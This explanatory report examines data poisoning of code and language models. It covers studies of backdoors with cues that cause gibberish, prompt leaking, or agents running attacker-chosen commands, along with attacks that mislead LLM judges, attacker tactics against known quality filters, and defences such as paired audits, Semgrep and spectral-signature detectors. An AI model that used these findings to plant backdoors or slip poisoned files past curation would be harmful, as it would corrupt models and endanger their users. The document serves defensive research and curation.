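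Hiding the insecure code made the attack less effective. In an experiment with a model of 350 million parameters, 0.2% of the fine-tuning files were poisoned. The direct attack succeeded on 41.9% of the relevant test prompts and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4%, where success meant that at least one of ten suggestions contained the insecure code. Screening that an attacker can get around may still be useful if getting around it halves the effect, so this result gives the barrier view some support. However, the models were small, and the poison went into fine-tuning, where each file has more influence than it would in pretraining.

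Zhang and colleagues used TrojanPuzzle to test whether curation responds to poison that has been shown to work. They compared 180 poisoned files with their clean originals, in three variants of 60 pairs. This is a better design than comparing Poison Fountain with GitHub, because the two files in a pair share a subject and an author's habits. The poisoned files' survival rates under the curation pipeline were 0 to 3.3 percentage points lower than the clean files', a difference of at most two files in a variant of 60 pairs.

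This test again used rule-based filters, and there was no reason to expect limits on line length to stop an attack that defeats a vulnerability scanner. The result does show that the attack leaves no trace in a file's format either. A learned filter might respond to something else in these files, but this comparison can't show whether it would.

The team tested two other published attacks with the same paired comparison. One plants a rare word as a trigger in movie reviews. Across 445 pairs, the poisoned reviews survived a sequence of individual filters 3.4 points less often than the clean ones, entirely because of a filter that removes unpredictable text. The published pipelines do not use that filter, and under them there was no difference. The other attack replaces a chat model's refusals with harmful answers. Its poisoned documents survived between 5.9 points less often and 6.4 points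 more often than the clean ones, depending on the pipeline. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which is trained to score educational value, rated the harmful answers almost the same as the refusals (0.93 versus 0.95).

### Poison that reads like noise

The clearest success for a learned filter is in *Winter Soldier*, where an Nvidia quality classifier rated every planted text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues could also separate the planted texts from ordinary data using only a measure of how predictable each text was to another language model. They list this among the limitations of their method.

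The computer search that picked the words was designed only to make training on the text change a model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret itself would. It did not reward natural-looking text, so it chose whichever sequence of word fragments worked best, and almost all such sequences are gibberish. A classifier that has learned what decent web pages look like can easily identify gibberish.

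A search could also take readability into account. That would presumably weaken the poison or make the search harder, but the paper did not measure by how much. It also did not report how many ordinary documents the classifier rated as low quality, so it is unclear how much ordinary data would be lost by removing the poison this way.

A check on predictability works in the opposite direction for Poison Fountain. The usual measure is perplexity,

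perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token | what came before)),

which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. The median was 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for real pages from FineWeb. A filter that removed the least predictable documents would catch the texts in *Winter Soldier* and rank the faulty manuals above the genuine web.

Learned filters are not always reliable, even on noise. The CISPA study also covered crawler tarpits, which trap AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One of them, Iocaine, produces strings of words, titles and links with no article. DCLM's classifier put 89.7% of Iocaine's output above the threshold, more than twice the share for Poison Fountain. The classifier responds to vocabulary, so it can give a high score to a page that makes no sense. In the complete pipeline, none of Iocaine's output reached the classifier,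 because the language check removed 93.9% of it and the rules removed the rest.

Another tarpit, Nepenthes, strings words together according to which words follow one another in real books or web pages, so each phrase sounds plausible but the whole is meaningless. Nearly all of its pages passed a widely used set of text-quality rules, but only about 1% passed a perplexity filter once the page markup was removed. DCLM's classifier passed these pages at roughly the same rate as English pages from the raw crawl. The three web pipelines kept between 2.0% and 6.7% of the pages, each removing the rest at a different step. Pages from a third tarpit had survived FineWeb's pipeline better, but when the researchers rebuilt their format, changing only the punctuation moved survival between 16.4% and 91.9%.

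These tarpit results are about web text, and code would behave somewhat differently. A random string of symbols does not parse, so ByteDance's syntax check, for instance, would remove it before scoring. Poisoned code therefore has to at least parse to reach a learned filter in such a pipeline, which leaves the filter with the harder cases. Noise like that in *Winter Soldier* would have to sit in comments or text strings.

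### Can a language model find faulty logic?

In *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance argues that a language model can correctly judge files whose good structure misleads human reviewers, such as the temperature function described earlier. Its main evidence is that a model trained on the scored data did better on benchmarks during pretraining than one trained on data filtered only by minimal rules. This supports using the filter to choose training data, but it does not show that the filter removes files with faulty logic, because removing data dumps and boilerplate could have produced the same gain.

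The report evaluates the scorer only against its annotator's ratings. The average error is 0.91 points but rises to 1.37 when every rating level counts equally, so the scorer is less accurate on the rarer ratings. ByteDance acknowledges that the scorer has trouble with files that should get a zero, such as configuration and data files, which are easier to recognize than a wrong comparison in an otherwise good function.

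Zhang and colleagues tested the ability that ByteDance assumes, but in the larger models that would serve as annotators, not in a small scorer. Hoping to replace manual checking, they gave six language models the same written criteria and examples as the human auditors, and had each model answer yes or no for each of the four faults in all 322 documents. The models' kappas ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human auditors.

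| Model | Documents flagged | Kappa with auditors | Defective documents flagged | Sound documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 0.57 | 79% | 18% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 0.56 | 82% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 0.48 | 81% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 0.39 | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 0.31 | 90% | 64% |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 0.16 | 45% | 24% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's other figures. The auditors found 68.0% of the documents defective, Kimi-K2 flagged 59.6%, and the two disagreed on about 20%. So both Kimi-K2 and the auditors flagged about (59.6 + 68.0 − 20) / 2 = 53.8% of the documents, which is about 79% of the defective ones. The calculation isn't possible for DeepSeek-V3.2 because it gave usable answers on only 261 documents.

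By this measure, the weak agreement is less discouraging than it looks from the kappas. Kimi-K2 caught about four in five of the defective documents and wrongly flagged fewer than one in five of the sound ones. If a developer discarded everything it flagged, defective documents would survive about a quarter as often as sound ones. No rule in the CISPA study came close to that. But Qwen3-235B reached its 90% by flagging nearly everything, and GLM-4-32B was only somewhat better than guessing, so a developer who picked an annotator without testing it could end up with one of these.

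The models did worst on faults that depend on the whole document. The auditors found broken logic in 59.6% of the documents and misuse of a real interface in 40.4%, but no model flagged more than 55.3% for broken logic or 28.6% for misuse. The models came closer to the auditors on nonexistent interfaces and false facts, which a model can check one line at a time. The weak results on logic are a problem for ByteDance's argument, which used faulty logic as its example.

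These are not the strongest models available, and newer ones would surely agree with the auditors more closely. The figures also mix code with text, so performance on code alone might be better or worse. But the models had an easier task in one respect, because they were given four particular faults to look for, whereas a filter's annotator has to weigh comments, names, structure and usefulness in a single rating.

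Other studies suggest that models also find faults in correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models to judge, without running tests, whether programs from three benchmarks met their specifications. The models rejected many correct programs even with a simple prompt, and more detailed prompts made this worse. They accepted buggy programs less often, though some models did so more on QuixBugs, a set of short algorithms with small bugs. When one model had to explain its verdicts, it accepted no buggy programs on two of the benchmarks, apparently because it had become stricter overall.

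So many false alarms would be a serious problem for a code reviewer. A developer with more code than needed can do without some sound files, so a strict annotator might still be useful if it rejects a larger share of faulty code than of sound code. It also matters whose sound code the annotator rejects. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that every judge model underrated the correctness of human-written functions, by 0.37 on average, while on average overrating model-written functions. In 19% of wrong rejections, the judge had misunderstood a statement in the code. In others, it complained about parts of the program it could not see. A quality filter that scores files without the rest of their project could make the same mistake. Poisoned files that resemble model-written code might be overrated even if the annotator were good at spotting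 their faults.

How much this affects a file's score depends on how many points the annotator deducts for a fault. If it took 3 points off every file in which it found one, then at Kimi-K2's rates defective files would lose about 2.4 points on average and sound files 0.5, a correctness gap of 1.8 points. At GLM-4-32B's rates the gap would be 0.6. The small scorer would then reproduce only part of the gap. A tidy file that starts at 7 and loses a point or two would still score well above the bottom tenth that Seed-Coder removes, but it might well fail a stricter filter, such as one that keeps only scores above 6.

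### Which poison gets through

Graf and colleagues found a similar division at a later step, when a language model rewrites training documents after filtering. Rewriting removed the effective part of unnatural poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense or repeat its instructions, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims meant to give a model a false belief. A rewriting model discards odd strings as clutter and keeps a claim because the document is about it.

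Files of garbled text are unlikely to pass syntax checks, language checks and a scorer together. Files that contain a complete piece of known insecure code are easy to find, but only if the developer searches for that code, and an ordinary quality filter does not search for it. TrojanPuzzle's poisoned files evade that search too, and rule-based curation treated them almost exactly like their clean originals.

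Faulty code that is fluent and well organized passes rule-based filters about as often as any other code. It is less certain whether a learned filter would reduce the amount of such code. A capable annotator told to look for errors would probably mark down many files that call nonexistent interfaces, fewer that misuse real ones, and fewer still whose errors are apparent only when a reader traces the logic from beginning to end. Published code filters give no reason to expect much more, since their developers have reported no tests on faulty code.

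The backup program that uses ECB encryption is even harder to judge, because none of the auditors' four criteria clearly covers it. A person or model checking only for broken code could correctly approve it by that standard.

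## How much a higher score helps an attacker

The ECB backup program's tidy presentation helps its author only if it changes how often files like it reach the training set. Suppose poisoned files make up a fraction p of the crawl, the filter keeps a fraction k of ordinary files, and the acceptance ratio is r, so that the filter keeps r × k of the poisoned files. The poisoned share after filtering is then

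p′ = p·r·k / (p·r·k + (1 − p)·k) = p·r / (1 + p·(r − 1)).

The keep rate k cancels. When p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the filter multiplies the poisoned share by about r. For example, if p = 0.1% and r = 2.2, the share rises to 0.2197%, while multiplying p by r gives 0.22%.

### Strict and loose filters

Nobody appears to have published an acceptance ratio for poisoned code under a learned filter, so any figure depends on assumptions. Suppose that the scores of ordinary files follow a normal distribution, and that the scores of poisoned files follow the same distribution shifted up by half a standard deviation. A filter with its cut-off z standard deviations above the ordinary average then passes 1 − Φ(z) of the ordinary files and 1 − Φ(z − 0.5) of the poisoned ones, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

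If the filter keeps the top 10% of ordinary files, z is 1.28 and 21.7% of the poisoned files pass, 2.2 times the rate for ordinary files. If it drops only the bottom 10%, z is −1.28 and 96.3% of the poisoned files pass, 1.07 times the ordinary rate. The poisoned files have the same score advantage in both cases, but most of them would pass the looser filter without it.

The table shows the same calculation for the keep rates of published code filters, and adds a column for poisoned files that score one standard deviation higher.

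| Filter | Keep rate | Ratio at half a standard deviation | Ratio at one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-Edu, Java | 92% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Seed-Coder | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stack-Edu, Python | 43% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Stack-Edu, C++ | 23% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, later training stage | 20% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| phi-1 | 17% | 1.9 | 3.0 |

These figures are rough. Most keep rates are shares of tokens, but the table treats them as shares of files. The Olmo 3 row assumes that the team's score buckets held equal numbers of files and that the team sampled evenly from the top 20%, though it used a weighted sample. The Olmo 3 team also repeated its data, so a poisoned file that passed Stack-Edu's filter would appear about three times in pretraining, and a high-scoring one could appear again in the later stage.

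The estimates depend on the assumption of equal spread, but files that a language model generates in bulk are probably more alike in quality than files by thousands of different programmers. If the poisoned files' scores had half the spread of ordinary scores, with the same average advantage, only 5.9% would pass the filter that keeps the top 10%. That is about 0.6 times the rate for ordinary files, because few poisoned files would score far above their average. But almost all of them would pass the loose filter.

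The ratio can also be much higher than in the table. *Gaperon* mixed 35 benchmark questions and their answers into 99,965 ordinary web documents. DCLM's classifier ranked all 25 questions from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. A filter that kept only that 5% would make these documents about 20 times as common, the highest ratio such a filter can produce. Nobody had written the questions to get past a filter, but their format, a short question with a direct answer, closely matches the examples the classifier learned to score highly. The sample is small and the corpus is web text, but the result suggests that a file in the right format can gain far more than half a standard deviation.

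### Whether the share matters

Multiplying the poisoned share of the training data helps an attacker only if the attack's success depends on that share. Souly and colleagues tested whether it does by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean data. They ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

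The researchers measured the gibberish that followed the cue by how much the cue raised the perplexity of the models' output, and they considered an increase of 50 noticeable damage. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked when the share was more than 20 times smaller. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in the attack's success when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

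To get 250 files through the filter that keeps the top 10%, an attacker would need 2,500 files with ordinary scores or about 1,150 that score half a standard deviation higher. For the filter that drops the bottom 10%, the numbers are 278 and 260. An attacker could easily generate any of these quantities with a language model.

But an attacker who could publish only 1,150 files would get 115 through the strict filter at ordinary scores, close to the number that failed in the experiment. At the higher scores, 250 would pass.

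Anthropic, which helped run the study, cautions in a summary that the pattern may not hold for more complex behavior such as backdoors in code, which earlier researchers found harder to achieve than gibberish.

### Behavior that is harder to plant

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared four attacks in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models the usual further training on clean conversations, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

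Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training. Two relied on a cue, which made the model produce gibberish in one attack and repeat its private instructions in the other. The third needed no cue and made the model favor one product over another, or a false claim over a true one. An attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably do so after that training, but its cue still changed the model's answers and often made them incoherent.

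The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens gave results similar to poisoning 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. A filter that doubled the poisoned share would therefore have helped this attack little if the share was already above 0.01%.

Larger shares of poisoned data seem to matter more for complicated behavior. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. Only the pretraining data was poisoned.

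With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack's success on the 4-billion-parameter agent depended heavily on the cue. When the cue was ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own requests, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. When the cue was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the agent did so for 10.5%. The ordinary cue worked better in larger models, with a success rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a developer's usual tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

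Hu and colleagues also tried smaller shares, using the rare cue and one training run per setting. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a 0.1% share, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, a slight rise they attribute to noise. The backdoor hardly worked at the lowest setting, even though its 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that produces gibberish. The 0.1% setting would correspond to about 500,000 documents. For an attack like this, doubling the number of surviving documents could matter a great deal somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%.

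Every model in this experiment saw the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents or their share of the data caused the drop. It also didn't test an agent writing code with subtle vulnerabilities, which is the attack closest to the backup program. Hu and colleagues call that case particularly concerning and leave it as an open question.

The largest experiment used a simpler, harmless backdoor. The *Gaperon* team planted 25,600 documents for each of two cues in the training data of models that learned from 2–4 trillion tokens. The cues were meant to make the models switch from English to French or German. This worked about 90% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 99% of the time in the 24-billion-parameter model, so simple backdoors can evidently survive dilution in trillions of tokens. But the team planted about 100 times as many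 documents per cue as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, so the result does not show that 250 would be enough at that scale.

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the results describe what poison does after it gets past the filters.

### What fades during later training

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether planted web comments would change what a model prefers. They wrote short exchanges that favored one company over a competitor, and made them 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favoring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The last column shows the increase after fine-tuning on clean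 conversations.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

For the largest model, raising the share tenfold from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points, so an acceptance ratio of 2 would have made almost no difference there. It would have helped more in the smallest model. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared.

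That seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which planted preferences outlasted later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different training data, amounts of training and test questions, and either result could change in a commercial model. Backdoors may last longer than preferences because clean examples don't contain the cue, so they do little to correct the response to it.

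Backdoors can also fade with further training. Souly and colleagues taught a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch languages at a cue, then continued training it on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

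In pipelines like Olmo 3's, high-scoring files also go into a later stage of training. The effect of a poisoned file that appears only early in pretraining has more time to fade. If the file's score also gets it into the later stage, the model trains on it again, with much less clean training afterward. No published experiment seems to have tested this, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison behaves in such stages.

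### From a published page to the training set

A quality filter is only one of the places where an attacker can fail. HALFLIFE, the method that Graf and colleagues developed for web pages, estimates the chance of getting through all of them by multiplying three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

The first probability is that an attacker can place text on a given page. The second is that the attacker's text is still there after a crawler downloads the page and software extracts the page's text. The third is that the page then survives filtering. The last two are each calculated only over pages that passed the earlier steps.

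For comments, the team searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid posting anything on real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with their own text. The text extractor kept 71.9% of these comments. Of the pages that reached the filters, 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality classifier. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so

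P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 comments in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated tools, and put the plausible range at 100,000 to 1 million. They also note that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's web corpus (0.067%).

A higher score can make little difference to an attacker. By the formula, if planted comments survived filtering as often as the original ones did (7.2% of the time), the attacker would need about 140,000 pages instead of 190,000. Access to the pages makes a larger difference. In the team's count of comment sections by platform, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, P(include) would fall to about 0.03% and the attacker would need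 roughly 800,000 pages.

An attack is very unlikely to work if any step it needs has a probability near zero. Graf and colleagues also considered advertisements, which let outsiders place content on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. So a higher quality score could not help an attacker get advertising text into training data drawn from Common Crawl.

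The 3.4% estimate is limited because it uses one public pipeline and treats Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' own crawlers. It may also be too high, because some sites may block automated comments in ways that stored pages do not show.

The figures are for web text and do not carry over to code. Placement is almost certain for someone who publishes a repository, which favors the attacker. But code also goes through steps that web pages do not, such as license selection, and nobody has published estimates for the whole sequence.

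### What an attacker gains by knowing the filter

The worked example assumed that the attacker writes tidy files without testing them against the filter. An attacker who can run the filter can test each file and publish only those that pass. If the developer uses the same filter and cut-off, all of these files pass and the ratio reaches its maximum of 1/k. This maximum is 10 for a filter that keeps the top 10% of files but about 1.1 for one that drops the bottom 10%, so keeping the filter secret matters far more when it is strict.

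Attackers may struggle to exploit quality filters in practice. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using results from public filters as feedback. The revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often, perhaps because the rest of each page stayed the same. Whole documents may be easier to improve, since a single rewrite without feedback changed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision from reject to accept for about 7% of the pages that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

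There is more research on misleading language models that act as judges. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack. In translation tasks, the most effective one succeeded in 94.55% of cases when the judge scored a single answer, and in 51.06% when it compared a deliberately poor answer with a good one. The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because any rise in the score beyond the measured change in quality counted as a success, however small. The comparison is harder for an attacker because the judge has to choose the poor answer.

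Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the poor answer won 74.0% of comparisons for summarizing code and 61.7% for writing code, compared with between 28% and 31% for mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that judges are easier to mislead when the criteria are partly subjective. This is a concern for quality filters because their rubrics include readability and usefulness.

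In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that attacks on models acting as judges succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, with the highest rate against Google's small Gemma 3 4B. Open models were consistently easier to mislead than proprietary ones, and up to 62.6% of the attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another. A majority vote of seven different models cut the success rate from Gemma's 73.8% to 19.3%, presumably because an input that misleads one model often fails on others.

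Attacks transferred less well between models in some of the tests by Li and colleagues. Those that a computer had optimized against one model often had little effect on another, while simpler attacks aimed at judges in general transferred better. The researchers also tested a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud service. Standard attacks had limited success, but a more elaborate one considerably raised the scores the judge gave.

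These results apply only loosely to learned filters. Many of the attacks depend on the judge following instructions in the text it reads, which a simple classifier does not do. Scorers built by fine-tuning a language model, such as Seed-Coder's or JD.com's, might be more vulnerable, but nobody seems to have tested them. The annotator model reads files much as a judge does, but it sees only a small sample of the corpus, so any one planted file is unlikely to reach it.

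### Released and private filters

Hugging Face and Nvidia have released their classifiers, and the method behind DCLM is public. Meta also used a quality classifier for Llama 3 but did not release the details of its training, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can learn more about models trained on open data, because the developers publish both the sources and the filtering tools. They do not say how much an attacker could gain from this.

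A private filter may still resemble a public one, because many developers use similar rubrics and ByteDance found that different annotator models can give largely consistent ratings. If the two filters' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, and each filter keeps the top 10% of files, about 47% of the files that pass the public filter would also pass the private one. That is 4.7 times the average pass rate, compared with 10 times for an attacker with full knowledge of the private filter and 2.2 times for files that score half a standard deviation above average. The correlation is an assumption, and a developer could lower it by using an unusual rubric or annotator.

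Secrecy also keeps auditors out. The published measurements of how classifiers treat planted questions, faulty manuals and restyled web pages all used released classifiers.

### Larger obstacles than the score

Near-deduplication can remove a larger share of an attacker's files than any filter in the table. If someone publishes 250 versions of one program with only small changes, and each is at least 0.7 similar to the others, the pipeline keeps one. That divides the number of surviving files by 250. A score half a standard deviation above average multiplies that number by about 2 at best. The attacker can avoid this loss by generating files that differ by more than small changes, as Poison Fountain does.

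Popularity rules can also make the score irrelevant. The Stack v3 favors the most-starred of several near-copies, so if an attacker copies a well-known project and changes one function, the dataset will usually keep the original instead, however neat the changed version is. The Stack v3 does not require stars for new repositories that are not forks, but a developer who trained only on popular projects would exclude those too.

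A file that an attacker publishes a week after The Stack's snapshot has to wait for the next version. License selection removes some files, and a developer with more code than needed may train on only part of what is left. Anthropic argues that the main limit on attackers was already getting material included at all, rather than the number of examples, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

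Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker publishes 1,000 clearly different files and half of them reach the filter. A filter that keeps the top 10% would pass 50 of the 500 files at ordinary scores and about 110 if they scored half a standard deviation higher. Both are well short of 250. A filter that drops only the bottom 10% would pass 450 or about 480, and both are more than enough if a simple backdoor is the goal. In this example, whether the attacker gets 250 files through depends on how strict the filter is, not on the higher score. If the same 1,000 files were near-copies of 20 originals, at most 20 would survive deduplication, and even perfect scores would leave the attacker far short.

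## Checks that could supplement quality filters

Curators of a training set can measure how a filter treats polished and faulty code without handling poisoned files. They can then see how much other checks have to catch.

### A paired audit

The audit compares the scores of several versions of the same function. The plain and documented versions of the batch-splitting function shown earlier do the same thing, so the difference between their scores is the style gap. To find the correctness gap, the curator copies both versions and changes the loop's limit so that the function always drops the last batch. This is a common mistake, and the file is harmless.

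A single function would reveal little, so the curator repeats this for a few hundred:

1. Collect functions that come with tests, and write a plain and a polished version of each.
2. Copy both versions and put the same ordinary bug into the copies.
3. Run the tests to confirm that the sound versions pass and the faulty ones fail.
4. Score all four versions with the filter as the pipeline uses it, including its cut-off and length limit.
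5. Average the differences between versions of the same function.

A useful check is to have a person polish some of the functions and a language model polish the others. If only the model's versions score higher afterward, the filter rewards the model's habits rather than tidiness in general.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe an audit that scores 200 functions from 0 to 10, with a cut-off of 6.

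| Version | Average score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, sound | 5.1 | 24% |
| Plain, with a bug | 4.9 | 20% |
| Polished, sound | 6.3 | 59% |
| Polished, with a bug | 6.1 | 53% |

The style gap is 1.2 points and the correctness gap is 0.2. If the correctness gap varies between functions with a standard deviation of 0.8, its average over 200 functions has a standard error of 0.8/√200, or about 0.06, so the correctness gap is real but small. With 20 functions, the standard error would be 0.18, and the curator could not distinguish the gap from zero.

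This result is worrying because the filter keeps polished functions with a bug more than twice as often as plain functions that work. The style gap is a problem when the filter barely responds to bugs, though it would not be alarming on its own, since many developers want documented code. It would be even worse if a bug lowered the scores of plain functions but not polished ones, since the filter would then be missing errors because of polish.

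Running the annotator on the same functions helps find the cause. If the annotator takes off 1.5 points for a bug and the small scorer takes off only 0.2, the scorer has not learned to penalize the bug as the annotator does, and adding more examples of faulty code to its training sample might help. If the annotator also takes off only 0.2, the curator should change the rubric or the annotator. The curator could also compare files only with others that have a similar amount of documentation, much as ByteDance set separate thresholds for different kinds of websites. That would reduce the advantage of polish but would not make the filter better at finding bugs.

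The audit covers only the kinds of bug the curator inserts, so it should report the gap for each kind separately. It should also include long files with a bug near the end, since some classifiers read only the start of a file.

### Checks on what the code does

Different content checks catch different faults. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, gives the example of a short Python program that registers users on a website. The program builds a database command directly from user input, which lets an attacker insert commands. It also calls a function that newer versions of the pandas library no longer have, and it doesn't handle database errors.

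**Resolving imports** means checking that the libraries a file imports exist. The registration program would pass because all of its libraries are real. The check takes little compute, but its result can depend on the language version. Another of the review's examples imports urllib2, which exists in Python 2 but not Python 3. Ordinary files fail the check even more often than Poison Fountain's code does, presumably because many import other parts of their own project. Zhang and colleagues give one example of each of the four kinds of fault their auditors looked for, and a search for nonexistent names could catch only one of the four examples.

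**Syntax checks and linters** also take little compute. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* describes how both were used to filter SwallowCode, a rewritten Python dataset. Its developers removed 9.7% of their samples because they did not compile, then dropped another 34.3% that scored below 7 out of 10 on the linter Pylint. Nearly all of Poison Fountain's code has valid syntax, so a syntax check would remove very little of it. Pylint's score depends largely on coding conventions, which a tidy file with a bug can follow perfectly. But SwallowCode's developers also took points off for overly long comments, one of the few published steps that work against excessive polish.

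Running the code is the most direct test of whether it works. For example, encoding a value and reading it back would expose the Swift program from Poison Fountain that writes an empty value whenever there is data. However, most files need other files, particular library versions or an outside service to run. The curator also has to isolate each program, since it may do damage.

If one processor took five minutes to build and test each of the 224 million repositories in the full version of The Stack v3, the whole job would take about 19 million processor hours, or 78 days on 10,000 processors. A large company could afford this, but many of the builds would fail, and the curator would have to repair them or discard the code.

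Tests also catch only the faults they cover, so the backup program's weak encryption would pass any ordinary test. Someone who plants a faulty repository can also include tests that it passes. The curator could have a language model write new tests, but a model that reads the faulty code may treat its behavior as intended.

**Security analysis** is the most likely of these checks to catch the backup program, because ECB is a well-known weakness that a rule can describe. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Cristina Improta tested the scanner Semgrep on 1,200 short Python samples. When none of the samples were poisoned, Semgrep raised 91 false alarms. Improta then replaced 60 secure samples with insecure ones that did the same job. Semgrep caught 35 of the 60 and wrongly flagged 80 of the others.

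When Improta replaced 240 secure samples, Semgrep caught 149 of the replacements, and its false alarms fell from 91 to 38. If the other samples stayed the same, the 53 false alarms that disappeared came from the replaced samples, so Semgrep had flagged about 22% of those, compared with 4% of the rest. Deleting everything Semgrep flags would remove many examples of secure code for the tasks where a model needs them.

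False alarms would also far outnumber correct detections in a large corpus. Suppose 1,000 of a million files are poisoned. If Semgrep caught 58% of them and flagged 7.6% of the clean files, it would flag 580 poisoned files and about 76,000 clean ones. People could not review that many, though a developer with enough other code could delete every flagged file. An attacker who knew this could make up for the loss by publishing 2.4 times as many poisoned files.

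Improta's samples came partly from benchmarks of known types of vulnerability, so Semgrep would probably catch a smaller share of the vulnerabilities in other code. Semgrep is meant to find risky patterns, so it would miss most of Poison Fountain's broken logic. A capable language model could look for such errors, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with human auditors.

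### Detectors that look for poison

Poison detectors look for signs that somebody has tampered with the data, and many of them do so in a model's internal representations. The spectral signature method starts by training a model on the suspect data. It takes the list of numbers R(x) by which the model represents each example x and subtracts the average R̄. It then finds v, the direction in which the examples differ most, and gives each example an outlier score

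τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

The method flags the examples with the highest scores as possibly poisoned. It works if the poisoned examples share something, such as a trigger, that sets them apart from the rest in the direction v. Activation clustering instead divides the examples into two groups by the model's internal activity and treats one group as poisoned.

Improta tested both methods on insecure code without a trigger, using three small models. The table shows F1 scores for spectral signatures and Semgrep, with a column for each share of poisoned samples.

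| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Semgrep | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Activation clustering scored no higher than 0.40, even with 20% of the data poisoned. On clean data, it classified only 39% of the samples correctly in one configuration and 99% in another. Semgrep did best. It caught about 60% of the poisoned samples at every poisoning level, so its score rose mostly because the share of poisoned samples grew.

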